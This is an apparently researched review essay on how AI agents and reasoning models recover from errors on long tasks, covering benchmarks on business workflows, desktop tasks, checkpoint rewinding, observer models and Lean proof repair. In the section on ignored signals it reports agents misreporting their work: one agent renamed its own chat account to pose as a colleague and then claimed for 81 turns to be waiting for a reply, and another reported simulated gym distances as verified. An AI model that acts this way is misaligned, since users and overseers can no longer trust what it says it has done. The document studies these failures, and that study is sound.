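The recovery formula uses a single recovery rate, r, for all task lengths and error types. If agents recover less often on long tasks, or rarely recover from errors they can't see, a rate measured on short tasks with clear error messages will overstate how much recovery extends the horizon.

### Recovery in larger business workflows

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated business work in seven settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A program builds each task by linking smaller jobs so that later jobs depend on earlier results. In the logistics setting, for instance, each leg of a freight delivery needs the record from the previous leg. Adding jobs makes a task longer without changing the kind of work.

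To measure a task's size, the researchers had a rule-based program complete it and counted the tokens in the program's tool calls and the replies to them. They sorted the tasks into five bands named after their upper limits: 64K, 128K, 256K, 512K and 1M tokens. Each model attempted 210 tasks per band. The scaffold summarises older text when the context fills up, so the agent never has to hold a million tokens in context at once.

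When an agent submits work that breaks a business rule, the environment rejects it with an explanation. Liu and colleagues counted a recovery if the agent passed a later check on the same goal. Within seven further checks, agents recovered from 87.9% of rejections in the 64K band but only 73.0% in the 1M band. All five models did worse at 1M, by between 8.4 percentage points (Grok 4.6) and 22.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol).

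Almost all of the fall in the recovery rate comes from goals that agents stopped checking. The share of rejected goals that never passed and got fewer than seven further checks rose from 10.4% to 24.7%, while the share that failed all seven rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Without the abandoned goals, the recovery rate was about 98% at 64K and 97% at 1M. Agents may have abandoned the hardest goals, so persisting would not necessarily have fixed them. Still, agents on long tasks seem to have given up more often rather than become much worse at fixing rejected work.

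Other results from the same tests point to early stopping. In one 1M task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages, with 90% of its allowed tool calls unused. The scaffold may explain part of this early stopping and part of the model's 22-point fall in recovery. On 50 finance tasks, the same model succeeded 18% of the time in the benchmark's scaffold and 84% in OpenAI's Codex, which also gave it more direct access to the tools. Models can finish long tasks despite many errors. Grok 4.6 completed a 1M task with 256 travel bookings after 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors.

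Losing old text from the context did modest damage. When summarising had removed earlier results that a job needed, agents passed the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the results were still there. Retrying reduced the gap to about two points, although agents without the earlier results needed twice as many extra checks.

Longer tasks also give agents more failures to recover from. Runs with at least one rejected goal averaged about three rejected goals at 64K and about 20 at 1M. Agents completed 27.4% of the 1M tasks in which they had work rejected. They would have completed less than 1% if they had faced 20 independent failures per task, with a 73% chance of recovering from each. The unrepaired failures must therefore be correlated, with several in some runs and none in others.

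### What a falling recovery rate does to the horizon

At an error rate of 1% per step, the recovery formula gives a horizon of about 573 steps for a recovery rate of 87.9% and about 257 steps for 73.0%. A forecast based on recovery in the 64K band would therefore overestimate the horizon on 1M tasks by a factor of 2.2.

A recovery rate that keeps falling with task length would also slow the growth of horizons. The share of unrepaired failures rose from 12.1% to 27.0% while the size limit doubled four times, or by about 22% per doubling. If the share of unrepaired errors kept rising at that pace, it would be proportional to N^0.29, where N is the number of steps, and the chance of success would be

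success over N steps ≈ exp(−c × e × N^1.29)

where e is the error rate and c is a constant. Setting this to one half gives a horizon proportional to (1/e)^(1/1.29). Halving the error rate would then make the horizon only 1.71 times as long instead of twice as long. After ten halvings, the horizon would have grown about 216-fold instead of 1,024-fold. If recovery started at the same average level but fell by Grok 4.6's 8.4 points, each halving would lengthen the horizon 1.79 times. With GPT-5.6 Sol's 22.0 points, it would do so 1.66 times.

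The optimistic view predicts the opposite. Recovery would still help agents get further, but the advantage would shrink as tasks got longer. The decline has a limit, because an agent can't leave more than 100% of its errors unrepaired. At 22% per doubling, the agent would reach that limit after six or seven more doublings, and its horizon would then follow p^N.

These numbers show the size of the effect but are not a forecast, because they are extrapolated from the two ends of one benchmark, and newer models could recover more often at every length. They also cover only failures that the environment reported.

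Outside such a benchmark, an agent can fail to recover from an error in four ways. The error may give no signal, the agent may ignore the signal, it may misdiagnose the cause, or it may be unable to undo the effect. Recovery usually requires avoiding all four failures, so its probability is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. An agent that avoids each failure 90% of the time recovers from 66% of its errors, and eliminating one type of failure completely raises that to only 73%.

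### Errors that give no signal

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents had missed on long desktop tasks. They built each task by chaining shorter ones, so that a value found in one application became an input in another. Six agents attempted the tasks. In each failed run, the researchers located the root cause (the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid) and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. They then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. The same agent continued from there with its earlier history and up to 100 more steps, but without being warned of the error.

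The 619 failed runs produced 2,250 such starting points. Explicit evidence of the error appeared a median of 17 steps after the root cause, and in 60% of the runs where it appeared, it came only at the final step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake, which became evident only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. On Terminal-Bench, too, visible signs usually came well after the decisive error.

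The table shows how often four of the agents noticed an error and how often they completed the task. A language model judged whether an agent's first thoughts after taking over recognised a problem in the earlier work. A task counts as completed if the agent finished it in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent (% noticed / % completed) | 0 steps after the error | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
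|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

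The other two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, noticed between 14% and 26% of the errors but never completed more than 1.2% of the tasks.

Neither measure falls steadily as the error gets older, but completion fell for all four agents in the table between 20 and 25 steps. The agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by step 25 they had lost the one that showed the original mistake. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences are easier to notice by then but the cause is harder to find. The comparison is weak because each column covers a different set of errors. A run could supply a later starting point only if it lasted long enough and explicit evidence had not yet appeared, so the number of starting points fell from 602 to 231.

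The completion rates also differ from the recovery rate in the formula. Every starting point comes from a run that the same agent had already failed, so the test leaves out errors that agents caught and repaired the first time. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the original, shorter tasks from a clean start when given three attempts.

When nothing signals an error, engineers can have the agent check for one. For example, an agent that has placed an order can open the order page and compare it with the request before continuing. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the annotating model labeled 43% of the errors as ones that the agent could have caught by rechecking its beliefs against the environment. The agent still has to decide which beliefs to check.

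Training can help agents detect more of their own errors. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries, most of which the model had produced with hints that the researchers then removed. On its own failures, the model detected 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, but its completion rate rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%. Training on successful runs of the same tasks had less effect, raising detection to 23.6% and completion to 0.3%.

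### Signals that agents ignore

Agents can also fail to use evidence already in their context. In 60 of the 95 failed runs, the record contradicted the error but no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

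Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan. But when they changed the plan, they typically changed only the next action and kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they repeated the same loop in a different form.

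The annotations are uncertain. Claude read each run and filled in the records, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. In the 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time, although the two methods defined the start differently. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot contradictions more easily. In about 16 runs, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent and the scaffold produced the final answer, so the agents had no further chance to respond.

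Engineers usually respond by adding a second model to watch the first. The annotating model labeled 74% of the errors as ones an independent reviewer could have caught, but nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on real coding work at Meta. An observer model reads the agent's record at fixed intervals and checks for loops, repeated tool failures and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds a problem, it inserts advice into the agent's context. For instance, it reminds an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy it already has.

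Agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs in which the observer intervened once and in 79.1% of those in which it intervened several times. A run counted as recovered if a language model classified the next 15 steps as showing progress and no repeat of the problem, so the agent may still have failed the task. Nanda and colleagues also found that agents sometimes recovered before delayed advice arrived, so the advice did not cause every recovery.

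Comparisons with unassisted agents show much smaller improvements than a 90.9% recovery rate might suggest. In one experiment, the observer found problems in 18.6% of its checks when it gave no advice and in 15.1% when it did. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the runs that did not recover and found that the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the advice (37%).

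### Errors that agents misdiagnose

Noticing an error turned out to help surprisingly little in the desktop tests. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs passed when the agent had noticed the inherited error and 12.2% passed when it had not. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. Some of the unaware agents may have succeeded because nearly a quarter of the root causes were errors in ending the task, which an agent might fix just by continuing to work. (These pass rates are for single attempts, yet they are higher than the completion rates for three attempts would allow. They seem to come from a more lenient scorer, so only the difference between them is informative.)

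Dokme and colleagues separated noticing an error from diagnosing it by varying how much they told agents. To find natural errors, they had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks in customer service, tool use and personal apps. A program replayed the 4,568 runs and flagged changes that differed from the expected result. In one typical error, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the software reported success. The 12 models then continued from just after 129 such errors. They were given no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a description of the error and a plan for repairing it.

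A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

| Help given | Errors corrected, 12 models | Complete recoveries, 12 models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-Sol | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
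| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Most models gained nothing from being told where the error was. They needed to know what the error had changed and how to reverse that change. GPT-6.1-Sol benefited somewhat from the location, particularly in customer service, where its correction rate rose from 24% without help to 37% with the location and 42% with a plan.

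The rates are low partly because no agent could have fixed some of the errors. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the errors with a demonstrated fix in customer service and tool use, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. But 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix were never corrected by any model.

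For errors with a demonstrated fix, between 67% and 100% of agents' corrections lasted to the end of the run, depending on the model.

The number of model calls needed per recovery varied much more. With a repair plan, a typical attempt took between 7 and 12 calls. Counting failed attempts as well, GPT-6.1-Sol needed 21 calls for each complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. At an error rate of 1% per call, an agent that needed 21 calls would make about one new error for every five recoveries. An agent that needed 415 would make about four new errors for every recovery, so it would add errors faster than it repaired them. These counts include the calls used to finish the rest of the task, so they overstate how many the repairs alone require.

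The repair plans came from researchers who already knew what had gone wrong, but a working agent has no such help. Engineers can give it a record of where each stored fact came from and what each action changed, so that it can trace a wrong result back to its cause. The annotating model labeled records of where facts came from as the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, more than any other remedy. In most of those 20 runs, the error was a fact or result that an agent had made up.

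### Effects that agents cannot undo

Some errors can't be fixed once the agent has made them. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 runs state by state to find when a fix stopped being possible. In all nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was when the agent took the wrong action. Noticing such an error sooner would not help, so the agent has to avoid the action or make sure beforehand that it can be undone. In 14 other runs, the error was still fixable at the end.

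Checkpoints let an agent undo damage to its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files every time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

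The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of hidden requirements. After every submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 62.2% when the agent carried on after a failed submission and 87.8% when it could rewind. The researchers also restarted 50 failed runs from their final states, using each method. Agents rescued 8% of these runs by carrying on and 30% by rewinding.

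One task was to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. An agent without checkpoints repaired the library, then ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It later created new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Agents that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost the library repairs. An agent using AgentRewind made the same mistake, returned to the moment before it ran the program and finished the task with the repairs intact.

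Restoring only part of the earlier state worked much worse. When the system restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, below the rate without any rewinding, probably because the context no longer matched the files. Without the note, success was 51.2%, probably because agents were more likely to repeat their mistakes.

Rewinding helped modestly on tasks that agents normally finished or failed quickly, and much more on tasks with medium and long runs. This is the best evidence here that engineering can counter the decline in recovery on longer tasks. If a long task were a chain of these engineering tasks, the rise in success from 62.2% to 87.8% would make the horizon about 3.6 times as long. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, which would make the horizon 1.3 times as long.

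The engineering tasks suit AgentRewind unusually well because many involve operations that the tools cannot reverse, and the feedback after each submission provides the signal that is otherwise missing. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to detect that an agent is stuck. It also can't undo anything outside the working files, such as a sent message or a payment, so those actions have to be checked beforehand.

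### Results that would show recovery keeping pace

The most direct test would place the same error in short and long versions of a task, with the model and scaffold fixed. Recovery would hold up on longer tasks if agents repaired the same share of errors in both versions. In Liu and colleagues' terms, agents would have to recover from about 88% of rejections at 1M, as they do at 64K. The planted errors should include silent ones, and the score should depend on whether the agent repaired the damage and finished the task, not on whether it noticed the error.

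The work needed for each recovery would also have to stay roughly constant. If an agent on a task 16 times as long needed many more calls to trace each error, a stable recovery rate would not reflect the extra work.

Even with a stable recovery rate, horizons would not grow faster than step accuracy improves. For recovery alone to keep doubling the horizon, the share of errors left unrepaired would have to halve each time, from 27% at 1M tokens to 13.5% at 2M and 6.75% at 4M. The loss of recovery on long tasks varies widely between models, as the difference between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Finding out whether this loss is shrinking from one generation to the next would require running the same test on successive models from one developer.

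## Whether closed-form deduction really lacks a check

Errors that give no signal are among the hardest for agents to repair, and a closed-form deduction gives no outside signal until the answer is marked. The expectation that models will do better on long agentic tasks than on long deductions rests on this difference. It holds only if a model that makes a mistake in a deduction cannot recover.

Whether closed-form deduction lacks a check depends on how the model works. Some models have to answer at once, while others write out long reasoning and can reread it. A grader may tell a model that its answer is wrong and let it try again, and in formal mathematics a program can check a proof and report the line that fails. Graders and proof checkers provide outside feedback, so a deduction that uses them is no longer strictly closed-form, though it requires the same reasoning.

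### Answers without visible reasoning

A model that must answer immediately has no written steps to reread. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, tested models under this constraint with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall the age and then the element without writing anything in between. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These rates fall faster than p^N. Gemini's 60% on two steps implies an accuracy of about 77% per step, which would give 46% on three steps instead of the observed 34%.

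Accuracy falls more sharply when the prompt supplies the facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of invented facts hidden among 16 decoy chains. All three answered at least 94% of questions correctly when the chain had up to three facts. With six facts, p^N would predict about 88%, but Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance. These models seem to reach a limit on how many steps they can take at once, rather than accumulating random slips.

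Models can sometimes revise an answer without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states instead of text. On 32% of questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three internal steps, then switched to another and kept it. Of these switches, 52% ended at the right answer. But an ordinary model has little room for such revision, because it performs a fixed amount of computation before it writes each token.

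Written reasoning removes that limit but does not eliminate errors. In *Omanic* (2026), models that wrote out their reasoning made fewer mistakes at every step of a chain of questions, but mistakes still became more common towards the end.

### Long reasoning and second thoughts

Early research suggested that models gain little from rereading their own work. According to Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback on whether an answer was right. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reported that they could, if the model always picked its most likely output and the request to check was worded without bias. That paper tested four models and reported no error bars.

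Both results concern models that were asked to check their answers after giving them. Newer reasoning models check their work unprompted, so Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what those checks achieve. They collected 3,427 answers to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They then used a language model to mark every point in the reasoning where a possible final answer was reached, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

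More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. If a model's first answers were 80% accurate, for example, a gain of 3.5 points would mean it had corrected about one in six of its wrong answers. In a deduction that chains such problems together, this would lengthen the horizon by about 24%, a small benefit similar to what the weakest agents get from environment feedback.

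Some of these late corrections are also trivial. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

However, Kang and colleagues' method misses any error that a model fixes before it reaches its first answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested this earlier stage by inserting a wrong first step into a model's own reasoning and letting it continue. Accuracy fell by between 3.7% and 11.4% for most models and not at all for Qwen3-235B. If the models had built on the wrong step, they should have failed far more often, so they evidently abandoned or corrected it in most cases. This fits the finding that thinking models largely resist self-conditioning. However, placing the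 error in the first step made recovery easier, because the model had all of its remaining reasoning in which to notice it.

Recovery from errors within the reasoning also varies with the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reached the right answer despite at least one detectable failure in their reasoning. On a set of visual puzzles, thinking models did so 23% of the time, two to three times as often as models without extended reasoning. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the models without extended reasoning recovered more often. On two other benchmarks, thinking models did better mainly by making fewer logical errors, not by recovering from more of them.

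A training experiment by Kang and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They trained two small models on worked solutions that stopped after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the longest solutions, which included the most rechecking, gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. As the accuracy view would predict, most of the gain came from better first answers, which accounted for 3.75 points, while later corrections accounted for 0.3.

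### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to correct

If self-correction weakened as models improved, deduction would fall further behind with each generation. The evidence that it weakens is Li's comparison, mentioned earlier, of three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, corrected the smallest share of its own errors, 5 of 30, while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168.

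This difference is too small to be conclusive. At GPT-3.5's rate, DeepSeek-Chat would have corrected eight errors instead of five, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The gap was clearer when the models could check and solve again up to three times, with GPT-3.5 correcting 68% of its errors and DeepSeek-Chat 20%.

Li's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. About 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were in the logic or the interpretation of the problem, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips. However, the models labelled their own errors, and Li did not check the labels against human judgments. The few problems that DeepSeek-Chat got wrong may also have been harder for any model, which Li could have tested only by giving all three models the same errors to correct.

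The experiment also tested only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often checking turns a right solution into a wrong one. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers. If checking had made five of them wrong, about 1%, it would have cancelled out everything the model gained by checking.

### How accuracy falls with depth

Even if models correct some errors as they reason, they still fail at long deductions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with a proof's depth, the number of rules on its longest path. The model has to decide whether a given statement follows from a list of facts and rules written in Prolog, a programming language. A rule might be that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X and s holds for X.

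The proof succeeds in half of the problems and fails in the other half, where the researchers altered one necessary fact. Only one rule can establish each conclusion, so the model never has to choose between ways to prove it.

GPT-5.5 was the best of eight models, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Guessing would give 50%, so a model would score 67% if it worked out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22, and most of the others were near chance beyond depth 10. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

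A proof of depth 20 can involve far more than 20 steps. Most rules have several conditions, each of which may need its own proof, so the problems grow from about 350 tokens at depth 4 to 2,500 at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22. If each fact or rule took 15 tokens, a problem at depth 10 would contain about 170 of them and one at depth 22 about 4,100. GPT-5.5 therefore began to fail at a length of the same order of magnitude as the 2,176 additions that GPT-5 managed in a single turn.

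This growth also makes the fall look more sudden than it is, because an ordinary exponential decline with the number of steps can look like a collapse when plotted against depth. Between depths 4 and 10, the problems roughly double in size every two levels. If a model solved 90% of problems at one depth, p^N would predict 81% two levels deeper, then 66%, 43% and 19% with each further two levels.

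Longer text by itself causes some of the errors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested four models on problems with a fixed length of about 2,600 tokens and asked about conclusions at different depths. The models recognised statements that appeared in the text as facts 99.1% of the time when the text contained nothing else, but 85.5% of the time in these longer problems, where accuracy fell further to 68.3% at depth 10.

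Beyond depth 10, several models answered "unprovable" to almost everything. Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as giving up, but uncorrected errors would have the same effect, since a proof that needs every fact fails if the model overlooks one. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements, citing obstacles that did not exist. It correctly rejected 91 unprovable statements but identified the missing fact in only 11% of those cases.

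The model could have caught these errors by searching the text in front of it to see whether a fact was really missing, whereas a wrong exchange rate might be hidden from an agent. For most models, the reasoning also stopped getting longer as the problems got deeper, much as agents on long business tasks abandoned goals they could still have reached. The 64,000-token limit on most models' output may have contributed.

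Training can raise the limit. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used a different set of logic problems, with depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these problems still scored 40% at depth 28, and only one of the six much larger models matched it. The paper attributes the small model's score to practice on the same kind of problem rather than to better reasoning in general.

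### Building recovery into a deduction

Developers can also add a check without feedback from outside the model. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) did this for a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. They gave the model the winning strategy, so it only had to carry it out.

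Splitting the puzzle into single moves, each in a fresh call to the model, usually worked better than solving it in one go. But if the model is given only the current board, it cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". Meyerson and colleagues overcame the same problem in the Towers of Hanoi by voting on every move, which works as long as the right move is the most common answer.

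Voting can reinforce an error when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, as sometimes happens in Checkers Jumping. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers. If the right answer has a 40% chance and all the wrong votes agree, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

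LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) first has the model generate the next move several times and accepts the move if all the answers match. If they differ, the model plans eight moves ahead, once from the current board and once from the board one move earlier. The system discards any plan that contradicts the moves it has already made. It then counts each remaining plan's answer for the disputed move as a vote and repeats the process until one answer leads by three votes.

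Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard from one position can be easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move with 15 checkers per colour right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per colour (195 moves), whereas single-move calls failed beyond 11 (143 moves). GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 per colour (323 moves). o4-mini's success at 13 fell to zero when the researchers removed the votes from earlier starting points, and to 28% when they removed the look-ahead.

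To achieve these gains, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution at 13 checkers per colour, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. LEAD also can't detect an error when all the first answers agree on it. For the largest puzzles, the researchers had to sample 70 answers per move to make such false agreement rare. Still, the model repaired errors that voting could not, without outside information.

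### Being told only that an answer is wrong

The simplest outside signal is a message that the answer is wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small mathematics model (1.5 billion parameters) to use this signal. They gave the model between one and five attempts at each question and, after each wrong answer, told it only that the answer was wrong. They trained a second copy on the same questions with one attempt each.

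On five mathematics benchmarks, the copy of the model with multi-attempt training scored 45.6% on its first attempt and 52.5% within two attempts. The other copy scored 42.3% and 43.2%. A second attempt therefore corrected about 13% of the first copy's wrong answers and less than 2% of the other's. Both copies received the same message, so the difference came from learning how to respond to it.

The grader's message is more useful than it looks because it arrives only after wrong answers. A model that rechecks its own work may change a right answer to a wrong one, but here the exchange ends once the model answers correctly. But the grader can send the message only because it already knows the solution, and a model working on an open question has no such grader.

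An untrained model may do worse after being told that it failed. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) told Qwen3.6-27B that it had previously failed to prove a theorem, without showing it the attempt. The number of theorems it proved fell from 45 to 33 out of 167. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, was unaffected.

### Proof checkers that point to the error

The theorems in that experiment were written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks every step of a proof and reports where and why it fails, so a model proving theorems in Lean gets roughly the feedback a programmer gets from running code. Li and Li kept each model and each failed proof fixed and varied only what the model saw before trying again. The table shows how many theorems each model proved in at least one of four attempts.

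| What the model saw besides the theorem and the instruction to prove it | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and the correct error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and the correct error message | 41 | 30 |
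| Notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proofs. Qwen copied the failed proof word for word in 17% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 61%. For Qwen, adding the correct error message reversed most of this decline, while a message from another problem helped much less, so the content of the feedback mattered. But neither model did better with any kind of feedback than by starting afresh.

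Qwen's recovery was also narrower than the totals suggest. It came mainly from 50 theorems whose failed proofs used the syntax of an older version of Lean, where the error message was in effect an instruction to update the notation. The message raised the number of proofs from 8 to 25 on those theorems, but only from 10 to 15 on the other 117. DeepSeek-Prover may have gained nothing because it had learned an older version of Lean's library and didn't know the new names for the things its errors mentioned.

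Longer sequences of repairs gave a similar result. On 11 theorems with up to 64 attempts each, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its failed proofs and their errors, while fresh attempts had a 62.8% chance of success. With so few theorems, this gap could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek-Prover, which had a success rate of 24.5% when it saw its failed proofs and errors and 75.3% with fresh attempts.

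A system trained to repair proofs does better. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the same 32-billion-parameter model with and without two rounds of correction based on messages from the proof checker Lean. With 32 attempts per problem, correction raised its success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 88.1% to 90.4%. On the harder PutnamBench, it raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 57 out of 644.

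In this comparison, the corrected version had modestly more text to work with, up to 40,000 tokens per attempt instead of 30,000. Without correction, the model needed 128 attempts to reach 90.5% on MiniF2F, so two rounds of repair helped about as much as quadrupling the number of attempts. When the researchers withheld the error messages but still let the model revise, its success rate clearly fell.

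The two studies differ in their models and problems, but training probably explains much of the disagreement. Half of the inputs in Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning were failed proofs for it to correct. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) isolated the effect of such practice and found that one model repaired 1.1% of failed proofs in a single try before training on repair examples and 27.4% afterwards. An error report, like the "wrong, try again" message, helps a model that has learned to use it.

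Li and Li's fresh attempts also depended on Lean, because a theorem counted as proved if any attempt passed, and without a checker nobody would know which attempt to keep. So their result is evidence against showing a model its failures, but it isn't evidence against checking the model's work.

### Scoring that hides recovery

Before concluding that models never recover in some kind of deduction, researchers must check that their scoring could detect a recovery. In August 2026, Noorain and colleagues scored models against a fixed list of correct values, which could not detect one. Their finding that none of 580 wrong steps led back to the list is therefore almost no evidence about the models.

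Each tool multiplied its input by one hidden number, added another and returned the remainder after a division. After a wrong value, a model could therefore return to the list only by luck, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. Across all 580 steps, the expected number of returns was 0.006.

Standard statistical diagnostics did not reveal the problem. Noorain and colleagues fitted a model that estimated how much an earlier error reduces accuracy. Under this scoring, the reduction had to be exactly 100%, but the fit gave 92% for one language model and 73% for another. The study covered only five open-weight models, and two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, supplied 845 of the 869 steps taken after an error. But the argument doesn't depend on the sample, because it follows from the scoring rule.

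It applies less strictly to closed-form deduction, because the premises remain in the prompt and a model that notices an error can go back and work out the right value. A complete absence of returns to the correct path would therefore be informative. However, measuring against one fixed path counts every other route as wrong. A model that abandons a mistaken approach and proves the result in a different way has recovered, but a grader comparing its steps with a reference proof would record a series of errors.

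### Checked and unchecked work

Both deductions and agent tasks can come with or without a check, so the type of task doesn't determine whether a model can catch its errors. A standard Prolog interpreter took at most half a second on the Prolog problems that reduced most models to guessing. If those models could have run the interpreter, they would have had an almost perfect check, and the deductions would have become ordinary agent tasks. An agent that enters a wrong amount into a form that accepts any number gets no more help from its environment than a model adding figures without tools.

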